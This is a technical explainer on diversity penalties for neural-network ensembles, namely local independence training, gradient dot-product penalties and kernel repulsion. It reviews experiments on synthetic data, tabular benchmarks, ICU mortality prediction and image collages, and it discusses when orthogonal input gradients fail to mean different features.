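The method aims to find a maximal set of accurate models, which is more ambitious than finding two different ones. A model counts as accurate if its training accuracy exceeds $1 - \epsilon$, for a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$. A set of accurate models is complete if no other accurate model is locally independent of all its members. A complete set is maximal if its members are locally independent of one another at every point of the input space and it is as large as possible. For the bird photographs, such a set might contain only a shape model and a sky model.

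With $D$ input features, at most $D$ models can be locally independent, because their gradients at each point must be nonzero and orthogonal to one another, and a $D$-dimensional space contains at most $D$ such vectors. Two features therefore allow at most two locally independent models. Three models come closest when their gradients lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each pair a squared cosine of 0.25.

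Most datasets support far fewer than $D$ accurate, independent rules, and nobody knows the number in advance. Ross and colleagues found that training too many members usually produced some models with low accuracy rather than models with similar gradients. A developer can therefore add members until accuracy drops, then use the largest number reached before the drop. This stopping rule is practical but does not prove that the set is complete, since training may have failed to find another accurate model.

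They also claim that members become simpler as the set approaches its full size, because a model that mixes several rules prevents other members from being both accurate and independent of it. In the linear example, suppose the training points fill the two quadrants where both inputs have the same sign. A single model can use the mixture $(1, 1)$ and make no errors. But the only directions orthogonal to it are $(1, -1)$ and its opposite, and $x_1 - x_2$ can take either sign within each class, so a second member orthogonal to the first would make errors. Two accurate, orthogonal members must therefore use $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

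"Simpler" here means only that a member cannot be split further into locally independent accurate models. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez left a general theory for later work, along with user studies of whether people find the members easier to understand.

Other researchers have since tried to describe all the good models for a dataset more directly. According to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), algorithms can now compute or estimate the whole set of near-optimal decision trees, additive models or risk scores for two-class tabular data. Such a set includes every slight variation of each good model, whereas a maximal set would contain one model for each independent rule.

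### Experiments with known rules

The first tests used artificial data for which Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez knew the correct set. They chose two functions on the square $[-10, 10]^2$ and kept only training points where the functions had the same sign, so either one gave all the labels. After training, they compared each model with both functions over the whole square, including the regions where the functions disagree. The three pairs were:

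- the two inputs themselves, $x$ and $y$;
- the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}y$ and $-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x + \tfrac12 y$;
- the curved functions $2xy$ and $x^2 - y^2$.

The third pair shows why the condition is on gradients rather than on which inputs each function uses. Both functions use both inputs, so no method that selects variables could separate them. Their gradients are $(2y, 2x)$ and $(2x, -2y)$, and the dot product is $4xy - 4xy = 0$ at every point. On all three datasets, ordinary training produced a blend of the two functions, while local independence training recovered both fairly well.

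An earlier method from the same group trains one model and then penalizes the next for using the same inputs. It fails even on the first pair because the first model relies on both inputs everywhere, which leaves the second with nothing to use. Training the members together avoids this because the first model can change to leave inputs for the second.

The larger dataset had eight inputs and four rules, each of which used its own two inputs and was enough to determine the training labels. For each rule, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez made a test set covering the whole input space, with labels from that rule alone. A model that had learned exactly one rule would score close to 1.0 on one of the four. Standard models from outside deep learning did nothing of the kind:

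| Accuracy on | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rule 1 test set | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Rule 2 test set | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Rule 3 test set | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Rule 4 test set | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

An ordinary neural network also mixed the rules. With the penalty, the members of a four-network ensemble each matched one rule closely. (A separate experiment on images was less straightforward, because the penalty could be satisfied there in ways that had nothing to do with the rules.)

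These results are the clearest evidence that orthogonal gradients can correspond to rules a person would recognize, but the data were favourable. All the rules had orthogonal gradients by construction, every rule was perfectly accurate, and the experimenters knew how many there were. The position of the training points also mattered. In the first two-dimensional dataset, the points come from the two quadrants where $x$ and $y$ share a sign. If the points fill those quadrants, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are the only perpendicular pair of linear models without errors. If all the points had lain within 20 degrees of the diagonal, the pair $(0.97, -0.26)$ and $(0.26, 0.97)$ would have fitted them just as well, also with no penalty. Each of those models mixes the two inputs, and the penalty would not have favoured the unmixed pair over them.

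The two-dimensional tests also differ from the simplicity-bias experiments of Shah and colleagues because the two functions in each pair are rotated copies of each other, so neither is harder to learn. Ordinary training failed on the two-dimensional tests by blending the two rules, not by ignoring a complex one. Success on these tests therefore does not show that the penalty can make a network learn a slab feature when a linear feature is available.

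### How the weight of the penalty matters

The 2020 paper compares local independence training with negative correlation learning on the two-dimensional data where random restarts gave essentially identical models. Ross and colleagues found that the gradient penalty produced clearly different boundaries even when $\lambda$ was very small relative to the prediction loss. Larger values made the boundaries perpendicular but slightly reduced accuracy on one dataset. Negative correlation learning could also make the members differ, but its results depended on $\lambda$ in a more complicated way.

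For a perfectly accurate pair of members with identical gradients, the gradient penalty adds the full $\lambda$ to the loss. It adds nothing for an equally accurate pair with orthogonal gradients, so the second pair has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. The penalty reduces accuracy only if the data do not support two accurate models with orthogonal gradients. Negative correlation learning does not distinguish between these pairs, and its members usually have to lose some training accuracy to lower its penalty.

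Too high a penalty weight can make negative correlation learning diverge. The gradient penalty stops pushing members apart once their input gradients are orthogonal, because the squared cosine cannot fall below zero. With the gradient penalty, a very large $\lambda$ instead produces members that have orthogonal gradients but are inaccurate.

### Benchmark data and extrapolation

Ross and colleagues next used five standard two-class datasets: mushroom, ionosphere, sonar, SPECTF (heart scans) and electricity. They split each one in the usual random way and also by distance from the origin. In the second split, which they call extrapolation, they trained on the half of the examples closest to the origin and used the more distant half for validation and testing, so every member had to make predictions for inputs with more extreme values than those in its training data.

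On the extrapolation split of the ionosphere data, where the task is to recognize useful radar returns, local independence training had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.87 for random restarts. On sonar, the two methods tied. The pattern fits the derivation, because members that agree near the training points but extrapolate differently should make less similar errors farther from those points. Whether that helps depends on whether some members extrapolate correctly.

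In the ionosphere experiment, Ross and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the number of members using validation examples that also came from the distant half. A developer who has only ordinary training data cannot do this. It also gave the gradient penalty an advantage over random restarts, which have no $\lambda$ to tune to the shift. The 0.96 therefore shows what the method can achieve with some labelled examples from the new conditions.

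Ross and colleagues standardized each input to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Some such convention is needed because the angle between two gradients depends on the inputs' units. For example, two linear models with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have orthogonal gradients. If the second input is recorded in units one tenth the size, its values become ten times larger, and the same two models have weights $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. Their squared cosine is now about 0.96, although neither model's predictions have changed. Whether two models are locally independent therefore depends on how the inputs are scaled, and for many datasets no scale is obviously the right one.

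We also can't learn much about features from a higher AUC here. The ionosphere inputs are 34 numbers that describe radar signals, and no one has a list of the rules a good classifier should find in them.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Medical records are easier to interpret because each input has a name. Ross and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographic data in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. They trained ensembles once on the full data and once on only 1,000 cases:

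| Training data | AUC, random restarts | AUC, local independence training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 0.684 | 0.711 |
| Full data (1,053,490 cases in all) | 0.750 | 0.750 |

With 1,000 cases, the penalty closed about two fifths of the gap between restarts trained on the small set and restarts trained on the full data. With the full data, it gave no benefit. A plausible explanation is that a small dataset leaves many accurate models to choose from, while a large one rules most of them out, so any further difference between members reduces accuracy.

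The paper describes the million cases as patient visits, but they cannot all be separate hospital stays, since *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* reports 53,423 adult admissions. The study took its selection of patients from *Predicting intervention onset in the ICU with switching state space models* (Ghassemi, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which had 36,050 patients. That would be about 29 records per patient. Records from the same patient resemble each other, so the full dataset holds much less independent information than its size suggests, though still far more than 1,000 cases would.

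The gain with 1,000 cases shows that the penalty can usefully regularize an ensemble when data are scarce. That gain could come entirely from the effect described by Ueda and Nakano's decomposition, in which averaging works better when members' errors covary less. The experiment did not reverse a shortcut or test on data from another hospital, so evidence that the members relied on different features has to come from their gradients.

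### What the clinicians saw in the gradients

Ross and colleagues plotted how each input's gradient varied across patients and showed the plots to intensive-care clinicians. Ordinarily trained models predicted a higher risk of death for older patients and for higher blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. They predicted a lower risk for higher body weight and higher urine output. All of this made sense to the clinicians. But the models also tended to predict a lower risk as creatinine rose, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine is another sign of kidney failure.

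In an ensemble trained with the gradient penalty, creatinine had the expected positive association with death in one member, and the other main inputs were split roughly among the members. The clinicians thought that creatinine, urea and urine output carry overlapping information about failing organs. In an ordinary model that already uses urea and urine output, creatinine adds little as a sign of kidney failure, so the model can give it a weight that looks wrong on its own.

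But the negative weight may not have been a mistake. A gradient describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, and at a fixed level of urea, lower creatinine means a higher urea-to-creatinine ratio. *The Urea–Creatinine Ratio as Marker of Catabolism* explains that muscle breakdown in critically ill patients raises this ratio, because muscle produces creatinine, and that a higher ratio is associated with death during long stays in intensive care. Sun, Wei and Li (2022), in *Blood urea nitrogen to creatinine ratio is associated with in-hospital mortality*, found a similar association among 1,137 patients with cardiogenic shock, using the same MIMIC-III database. Low creatinine alone can also be a warning sign. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality* cites earlier studies that linked it to death in intensive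 care, possibly through low muscle mass.

The two signs can therefore both be right, since they describe different relationships. The penalty may even have encouraged the change of sign. Suppose a model had only two inputs, urea with weight 1 and creatinine with weight −0.3. Any model orthogonal to it must have weights proportional to $(0.3, 1)$, and to be accurate it would presumably need both to be positive. Creatinine would then get a positive weight whatever its true effect at a fixed level of urea. The real models had many more inputs, so the penalty did not force this outcome, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the second member as a correction of the first.

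The case also shows a limit of the method in data where every input has a clear name. One member can rely on urea and another on creatinine, and their gradients will be orthogonal. But the two measurements often rise together in real patients, because both can reflect failing kidneys, so the members use different blood tests but arguably the same fact about the patient. If that fact were a shortcut, both members would fail when it stopped predicting death. The random changes in the definition of local independence move each input separately, so they don't reflect how inputs vary together in the data.

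### Later tabular models and a larger test

Random restarts are no longer the strongest baseline for tabular data. *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) reports that TabM, an efficient ensemble introduced that year, outperformed an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks, especially on examples whose labels were hard to predict. A method that beat random restarts in 2020 therefore may not beat current methods. Newer work on ensembles like TabM still tends to measure diversity in the members' outputs. *LoMETab* (2026), for example, uses the divergence between members' predicted probabilities, the share of examples on which they choose different classes, and Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity.

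*TANGOS* (2023) uses orthogonal gradients within a single tabular network. It penalizes overlap between the input gradients of the network's hidden units, so that different units respond to different inputs. The penalty is meant to improve one model's accuracy on new data, and it does not produce a set of alternative models that a person could choose between.

The 2018 and 2020 experiments used small, fully connected networks, with at most a few dozen inputs in most of the tests. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) provides an independent comparison at a larger scale, using ensembles of ten ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Local independence training reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for random restarts. On corrupted versions of the images, the figures were 78.2% and 78.1%. The large gain seen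 on the ionosphere data did not recur, but neither test contained a known shortcut, so the comparison does not show whether the members had learned different features.

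## Setting up the gradient penalty for image classifiers

Teney and colleagues developed a penalty for image classifiers that is very similar to the one in local independence training, and learned of that work only after writing their paper. They also use the ensemble differently, training a large set of members and then picking one instead of averaging them all.

### The loss and one training step

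Teney and colleagues divide each member into a feature extractor $f$, which all the members can share, and a small classifier $g_i$ of its own. The extractor turns an image $x$ into features $h = f(x)$. In their simplest experiments it does nothing, and $h$ is just the pixels. The similarity of members $i$ and $j$ at $h$ is the dot product of their gradients,

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^{\star}(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^{\star}(h),$$

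where $g^{\star}$ is the score of the class that the member ranks highest. The full loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i \circ f) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h^k).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a member's ordinary classification loss and $k$ runs over the training images. Every member needs different starting weights, since two identical members would receive identical updates and never separate. Each training step then goes as follows:

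1. Draw one mini-batch of labelled images and pass it through every member.
2. Compute each member's classification loss.
3. For each member and image, compute the gradient of the top score with respect to $h$, and keep the record of this computation.
4. Compute the dot product for every pair of members at every image, and add them up.
5. Add $\lambda$ times this sum to the classification losses, differentiate the total with respect to all the weights, and update them.

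All the members can use the same mini-batch, which saves computation. Teney and colleagues saw no difference when they gave each member its own. One backward pass on the scores summed over the batch gives the input gradient for every image, provided that no layer mixes images, as batch normalization does during training.

Step 5 requires second derivatives because the penalty contains a gradient. Software computes them by running a second backward pass through the record of the first, without building the full matrix of second derivatives. Drucker and LeCun introduced this technique in 1992 as double backpropagation, to improve single networks.

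### Results on the collages

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four greyscale tiles, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each collage has one tile each from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (objects). A collage with label 0 contains a handwritten 0, a house number 0, a pullover and a car, while one with label 1 contains a handwritten 1, a house number 1, a coat and a truck. In the 51,200 training collages, any one tile is enough to determine the label.

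In each of the four test sets of 10,240 collages, one tile still matches the label, while the other three show a random choice from their two classes. A member that relies on the digit alone scores close to 100% on the digit test set and about 50% on the others.

Teney and colleagues shrank the collages to 16 by 16 pixels and used very small networks as members, with two hidden layers of 16 units. They trained the members for 65 passes through the data with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256. The table gives the accuracy of the best member on each test set. For the upper bounds, they trained the same network on collages in which only one tile predicted the label.

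| Training | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts, 32 members | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 members | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| Gradient penalty, 32 members | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 members | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |

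All 32 restarts used only the digit. With the penalty, every run produced members that used each of the four tiles. The best of 96 members achieved 87% of the possible improvement over chance on house numbers, 79% on clothing and 63% on objects.

These figures use oracle selection, meaning that Teney and colleagues picked the best member separately for each test set. But luck cannot explain them. The accuracy of a member that guesses has a standard error of about half a percentage point on 10,240 collages, so even the best of 96 guessing members would rarely exceed 52%. Regularizers that act on each network separately did not help much either. The best one, dropout on the pixels, averaged 65.3%, and penalties on the length of the gradient averaged 62.3%.

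Most members specialized. In the 32-member sets, the best member on house numbers scored 79.3% there and between 51% and 52.2% on the other tiles. The best member on objects was less specialized, scoring 59.6% on objects and 56.1% on clothing. It scored 50.4% on digits, so it must misclassify many ordinary collages that a restart gets right. The penalty therefore moved this member well away from the most accurate solution, and the members of the set are not equally accurate.

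The collages make it easy to produce members that differ in ways a person would recognize, such as one that relies on the digit and another that relies on the clothing. Each feature has its own fixed pixels, so two members that use different tiles automatically have orthogonal gradients. However, two members can also have orthogonal gradients while using different pixels of the same tile. In a set of 32 members, many have to share one of the four tiles, and Teney and colleagues found that more members relied on digits and clothing than on the other two features. When they trained the members one after another, members that shared the digit lowered the penalty by using different pixels of it.

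In their pictures, each member's gradient is concentrated on one part of the collage. For these pictures, they trained the members on collages shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, so each tile had only four pixels. The gradients could look much less tidy on a larger image.

### Dot product or squared cosine

The two groups disagree about whether to normalize the gradients. Ross and colleagues found it helpful to divide the dot product by the gradients' lengths, and they penalize the square of the resulting cosine. Teney and colleagues tried cosine distances, the determinant of the matrix of dot products and a soft maximum over pairs, and none worked better than the plain sum of dot products. They also report that normalizing the gradients, including to unit length, did not work. This is hard to reconcile with their result for cosine distances, since the dot product of two unit-length gradients is their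 cosine.

They add that squaring each entry of a gradient before comparing it with another gradient "did not work at all". The penalty of Ross and colleagues squares the cosine instead, so this result is not direct evidence against it.

The main argument for the squared cosine over the dot product is that members cannot lower it by becoming less sensitive to everything. If two members have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, their dot product is 4 and their squared cosine is 0.5. Halving both gradients lowers the dot product to 1 but leaves the squared cosine at 0.5, because the members still depend on the same inputs in the same proportions. The squared cosine is also smallest when the gradients are at right angles, whereas the dot product can fall below zero as they turn in opposite directions, and further as they then grow longer. Taking the absolute value of each gradient entry first keeps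 the dot product from going negative. Teney and colleagues found that this variant performed about as well as the plain version. It is stricter, since it reaches zero only if no input affects both members.

An advantage of the dot product is that it gives most weight to images where both members respond strongly. The cosine counts every image equally, including those where a confident member's gradient is tiny and its direction may be mostly noise. This could be why normalization failed for Teney and colleagues. By default, they differentiated the score after the sigmoid function, which makes the gradients of confident predictions very small. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by differentiating the log-odds.

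Shrinking gradients cannot explain the collage results, because members trained with a penalty on gradient length alone still relied on the digit. Both measures take only a few lines of code, so it makes sense to try both and record the cosine in either case.

### Which gradient to compare

A classifier with several classes has several outputs, each with its own gradient. Teney and colleagues got the best results with the gradient of the top predicted score, and the gradient of its logit seemed to work equally well. The score of the true class and the classification loss both did worse. Trinh and colleagues nevertheless use the log-probability of the true class in a related method, because they want members to learn different features that explain the correct label. Once the members classify most training images correctly, the top class and the true class are usually the same, so the choice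 between them matters mainly early in training. Either choice needs one backward pass per member, while comparing the gradients of all outputs would need one pass per class for each member.

The penalty can use gradients with respect to pixels or to features from a shared extractor. On the collages, Teney and colleagues used pixels, so the penalty compares positions in the image. For photographs, they used the outputs of a pretrained ResNet, which averages each feature channel over the whole image, so the penalty compares channels and ignores position. Feature gradients take much less compute, but they make sense only if all the members share the extractor. With separate extractors, channel 10 in one member has no particular relation to channel 10 in another, so only the pixel gradients are comparable. A frozen shared extractor also limits what the members can learn, because no classifier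 trained on its features can use a bird's shape if those features contain no information about it.

With the ResNet features, Teney and colleagues got clearly better results when they multiplied each gradient by the features, entry by entry, before taking the dot product:

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \big(h \odot \nabla_h g_i^{\star}\big) \cdot \big(h \odot \nabla_h g_j^{\star}\big).$$

Multiplying each gradient elementwise by the features removes channels that are inactive in the image. Suppose the features are $(2, 0, 1)$ and two members have gradients $(1, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 4, 1)$. The plain dot product of the gradients is 16, all of it from the second channel, which is inactive in this image. Multiplying by the features gives $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, whose dot product is zero because the members rely on different active channels. Gradients without this multiplication worked very well on the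 collages.

The product also does not depend on the units of the inputs, unlike the angle between bare gradients. If a channel's values become ten times larger, its gradient becomes ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. This is useful in practice because feature channels can differ greatly in scale. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) uses a related measure, the cosine similarity between the members' Grad-CAM maps, which combine gradients and features to show the image regions that most affect a prediction. In ordinary ensembles on four image datasets, members with more similar maps usually agreed more in their predictions.

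The activation function matters too. Ross and colleagues found that their penalty worked well with ReLU and softplus units but inconsistently with sigmoid and tanh, perhaps because those two level off far from the data while ReLU and softplus continue in a straight line. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, behaved most consistently on synthetic data. Teney and colleagues used leaky ReLU.

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active, so the gradient of its logit there depends on the weights but not on the biases or the exact input. A penalty on logit gradients alone therefore gives no training signal to the biases or to a shared feature extractor that supplies the network's inputs. A developer who also wants to train the extractor can multiply the gradients by the features, which gives the extractor a training signal.

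### Penalty strength and the number of members

Ross and colleagues searched 16 logarithmically spaced values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 10 and found similar behaviour across several orders of magnitude. That range is a reasonable start for the squared cosine, which always lies between 0 and 1. The dot product has no fixed scale, so a $\lambda$ that suits one network may be far too large or small for another.

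The right $\lambda$ also depends on the number of members. On the intensive-care data with 1,000 cases, Ross and colleagues got similar improvements from 2 members with $\lambda = 1$ and from 13 members with $\lambda \approx 0.005$. Part of the difference in $\lambda$ arises because each pair of members adds a penalty term, and 13 members form 78 pairs while 2 members form only one. Each member of an ensemble of $M$ has $M - 1$ partners, so a simple first guess is to keep $\lambda(M-1)$ constant when $M$ changes.

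Choosing $\lambda$ is harder when the aim is to escape a shortcut. On a dataset of photographed activities, Teney and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using the OOD test set and found no reliable way to choose it without that set. The comparison with competing regularizers is fair because they were tuned the same way. However, a developer without OOD examples should expect worse results.

If the ensemble has too few members, one may mix the intended feature with a shortcut, and if it has too many, several may each learn only part of the intended feature. Teney and colleagues generally did best with 64 or more members, but they can't guarantee a robust member at any ensemble size. On the collages, most of the gain came with the first 8 members, and the average dipped to 72.9% at 16, which they attribute to noise between runs. Ross and colleagues needed at most 13 members for tabular data.

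### Repelling members with a kernel

Trinh and colleagues developed another way to separate input gradients, called first-order repulsive deep ensembles. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where the members of an ensemble serve as samples from the posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data. A repulsive force keeps the samples from converging to the same solution.

For each image, they scale every member's gradient to length 1, giving a vector $s_i$. The similarity of two members is then

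$$k_{ij} = \text{average over images of } \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2b}\,(s_i - s_j)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s_i - s_j)\right).$$

This is a kernel, a function that equals 1 for identical gradients and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $b$ follows the median distance between members during training, which keeps the kernel from vanishing. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets how much each direction in input space counts. Trinh and colleagues state the method as an update rule, which is equivalent to each member $i$ reducing

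$$L_i = -\log p(\theta_i \mid \text{data}) + \log \sum_j k_{ij}$$

while the others stay fixed. In practice, the first term is the usual cross-entropy with weight decay, and the second grows when a member's gradients are close to the others'.

If every direction counts equally, the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos$, and the kernel becomes $\exp(-(1-\cos)/b)$. The kernel keeps falling after the gradients pass a right angle, so the method pushes members towards opposite gradients, while the squared cosine is smallest when the gradients are orthogonal. The method has no explicit $\lambda$, but the published algorithm divides the repulsion by the batch size, so changing the batch size also changes how strong the repulsion is relative to the average classification loss.

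The main version, labelled PCA below, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which training images vary most, and repels the members more strongly along them. Because the gradients have a fixed length, the members come to depend more on these directions and less on those in which images hardly vary. The table adds the kernel method and CIFAR-100 to the earlier comparison of ten-member ResNet-18 ensembles. The corrupted images cover 19 types of corruption, such as blur and noise:

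| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 96.3% | 78.1% | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| Local independence training | 96.4% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 54.4% |
| Kernel, all directions equal | 96.3% | 78.0% | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Kernel, PCA | 96.1% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| Kernel, mixture of the two | 96.4% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 55.3% |

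Repulsion alone did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Accuracy improved only when Trinh and colleagues added information about which directions matter, and the gain was small on the harder TinyImageNet data, from 31.8% to 32.2%. The gains might come mainly from relying on high-variance directions rather than from diversity. To check, they gave ordinary restarts similar information through the assumed distribution of the first-layer weights. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose only from 78.1% to 78.7%, so repulsion probably contributes something. Like the earlier comparison, these tests do not identify which features the members used.

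### What the penalty costs

Local independence training took about 1.5 times as long as random restarts in experiments by Ross and colleagues. Computing the second derivative also uses more memory. The kernel method slowed training more, taking 101 seconds per epoch compared with 31 for restarts when Trinh and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-100. They suggest computing the repulsion only in some epochs or on part of each batch.

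With another network, a WideResNet, ten members trained with the PCA kernel matched or beat 30 restarts on corrupted images but did worse than restarts on clean ones. Each epoch with the kernel takes about three times as long, so the two ensembles take roughly the same time to train, but the smaller one needs a third of the computation for each prediction.

Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of members. Teney and colleagues could run all their experiments on a laptop with a modest graphics card because their members are tiny. Each collage network has about 4,400 weights, so 96 of them have about 420,000, while a single ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million. The researchers expected the method to work on complete networks too, but lacked the hardware to try it.

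The number of pairs grows faster, from 28 for 8 members to 4,560 for 96. For small classifiers this matters little, since a dot product is cheap compared with running a network. The plain dot product also allows a shortcut in the calculation. If $v_i$ is member $i$'s gradient, then

$$\sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j = \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 - \sum_i \|v_i\|^2,$$

which needs no loop over pairs. For other similarity measures, *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a cheaper scheme that computes the diversity term for one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. Applied to gradients, this would require double backpropagation for only two members at a time.

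Recent work uses related tools for other purposes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a single model's reliance on a concept the developer has identified as unwanted, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Yunis diversified networks through their weights, internal representations and outputs rather than their input gradients. The three designs described here still seem to be the natural starting points for training a set of members with different input gradients. Ross and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues have released their code.

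### Warning signs during training

The total loss can look healthy while the method fails, so it helps to record each member's classification loss, the length of its gradients and the cosine for each pair. Several patterns deserve attention:

- **One member's loss stays high.** The set may have too many members or too large a $\lambda$. On the collages, however, a member that relied on the object tile would also have a high loss, because that tile is hard to classify. A member at chance on the training data is useless, but one that is clearly above chance may have found a difficult feature and is worth testing before anyone discards it.
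- **The dot product falls but the cosine does not.** The members are becoming less sensitive to all inputs and still depend on the same ones.
- **The dot product is far below zero.** The members' gradients point in opposite directions, possibly along the same feature. A smaller $\lambda$ or absolute values should help.
- **The cosine is already close to zero without the penalty.** A low value at the end of training then says little about the penalty's effect. In the benchmark tests of Ross and colleagues, restarts had average squared cosines between 0.8 and 1, so the penalty had a lot to remove.
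- **The cosine falls but the members still make the same errors.** On a random split of the electricity data, Ross and colleagues reduced the average squared cosine from about 1 to 0.3, yet the correlation between members' errors fell only from about 1 to 0.9.

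## When orthogonal gradients do not mean different features

On the electricity data, members kept making nearly the same errors after the penalty had moved their gradients apart. One likely reason is that an input gradient measures the effect of changing each input number by itself, while in real data many of those numbers change together. Members can therefore rely on the same feature even when their gradients are orthogonal, or on different features when their gradients are far from orthogonal.

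### Two counterexamples

Orthogonal gradients do not guarantee that two models rely on different features. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every photograph. One model outputs the brightness of the left pixel and another outputs that of the right. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the squared cosine is zero and the penalty is fully satisfied. But the two models give the same output for every photograph, including those from new conditions, as long as the two pixels stay equal.

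It is not necessary either. Let $z_1$ describe a bird's shape and $z_2$ the colour of the sky, and suppose the two vary independently among photographs of the same class. The camera records them in a mixed form, as

$$x = (z_1 + z_2,\; z_2).$$

A model that relies only on shape has to compute $x_1 - x_2$, so its gradient is $(1, -1)$. A model that relies only on the sky outputs $x_2$, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The dot product of these gradients is −1 and their squared lengths are 2 and 1, so their squared cosine is 0.5. The pair therefore incurs a substantial penalty, although the two models share no feature.

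The members that used urea and creatinine to predict deaths in intensive care are a milder example of the same problem as the equal pixels, because the two blood tests often rise together. Teney and colleagues acknowledged in a reply to a reviewer that their method cannot guarantee that it separates features in a way that is meaningful to people or reflects causes.

### Weighting the gradients by how the data vary

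Both counterexamples come from the same step in the derivation of local independence, which adds a small random change $\delta$ with equal spread in every direction. If $\delta$ instead has the covariance of the data, $\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2\Sigma)$, the rest of the derivation goes through as before and the correlation between the two outputs becomes

$$\rho_\Sigma(f, g) = \frac{\nabla f^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla g}{\sqrt{\nabla f^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla f}\;\sqrt{\nabla g^{\top}\Sigma\,\nabla g}} .$$

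For the equal pixels, with a variance of 1, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1. The numerator is then 1, both square roots are 1, and the correlation is 1, as it should be for two models that always agree. For the mixed recording, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have a variance of 1,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (1, -1)\,\Sigma = (1, 0),$$

and the product of $(1, 0)$ with the sky model's gradient $(0, 1)$ is zero. The weighted measure gives the right answer in both cases. It also does not depend on the units of the inputs, because a change of units alters the gradients and the covariance in ways that cancel.

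The choice of covariance matters because, for linear models, $\rho_\Sigma$ is exactly the correlation between the two models' outputs over the data used to compute $\Sigma$. Over all the training photographs, a shape model and a sky model have highly correlated outputs, because both give high scores to birds and low scores to everything else. Computing $\Sigma$ from all of them would therefore make the penalty discourage accurate members from agreeing, which was the problem with negative correlation learning. Computing $\Sigma$ within each class avoids this. Among photographs of birds, the exact outline of the bird and the exact shade of the sky can still vary independently, and that variation can separate the two features.

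A single covariance matrix is also a crude description of photographs, because both the directions in which an image can realistically change and the network's gradient differ from image to image. A better weighting would use the realistic directions of change near each image, which is roughly the aim of the methods with learned representations below.

### A penalty that favours the wrong model

In *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) define different features without using input gradients. They call two variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ orthogonal if they are independent given the label and together determine the input through a smooth, reversible mapping. Their example is a photograph's foreground object and its background. They then construct data in which the best classifier based on $Z_1$ and the best classifier based on $Z_2$ have non-orthogonal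 gradients, for the same reason as in the mixed recording above.

More troublingly, they prove that a penalty on the squared cosine between two models' gradients can favor reusing the same features. If the first model was trained on $Z_1$, the second can have a lower penalized loss by reusing part of $Z_1$ than by using $Z_2$.

A small case of their construction has three features, $u$, $v$ and $w$, which predict the label equally well and are independent within each class. Let $u$ and $v$ be two properties of the sky, and $w$ the shape of the bird. The recorded inputs are

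$$a = u - w, \qquad b = v + 2u - 2w, \qquad c = w.$$

The existing model uses both properties of the sky. It computes $u + v$, which equals $-a + b + c$, so its gradient is $(-1, 1, 1)$. The developer can add one of two equally accurate models:

| New model | Computation | Gradient | Squared cosine with existing model | Same, weighted by within-class covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, $w$ | $c$ | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 1/3 | 0 |
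| One sky property, $u$ | $a + c$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 1/2 |

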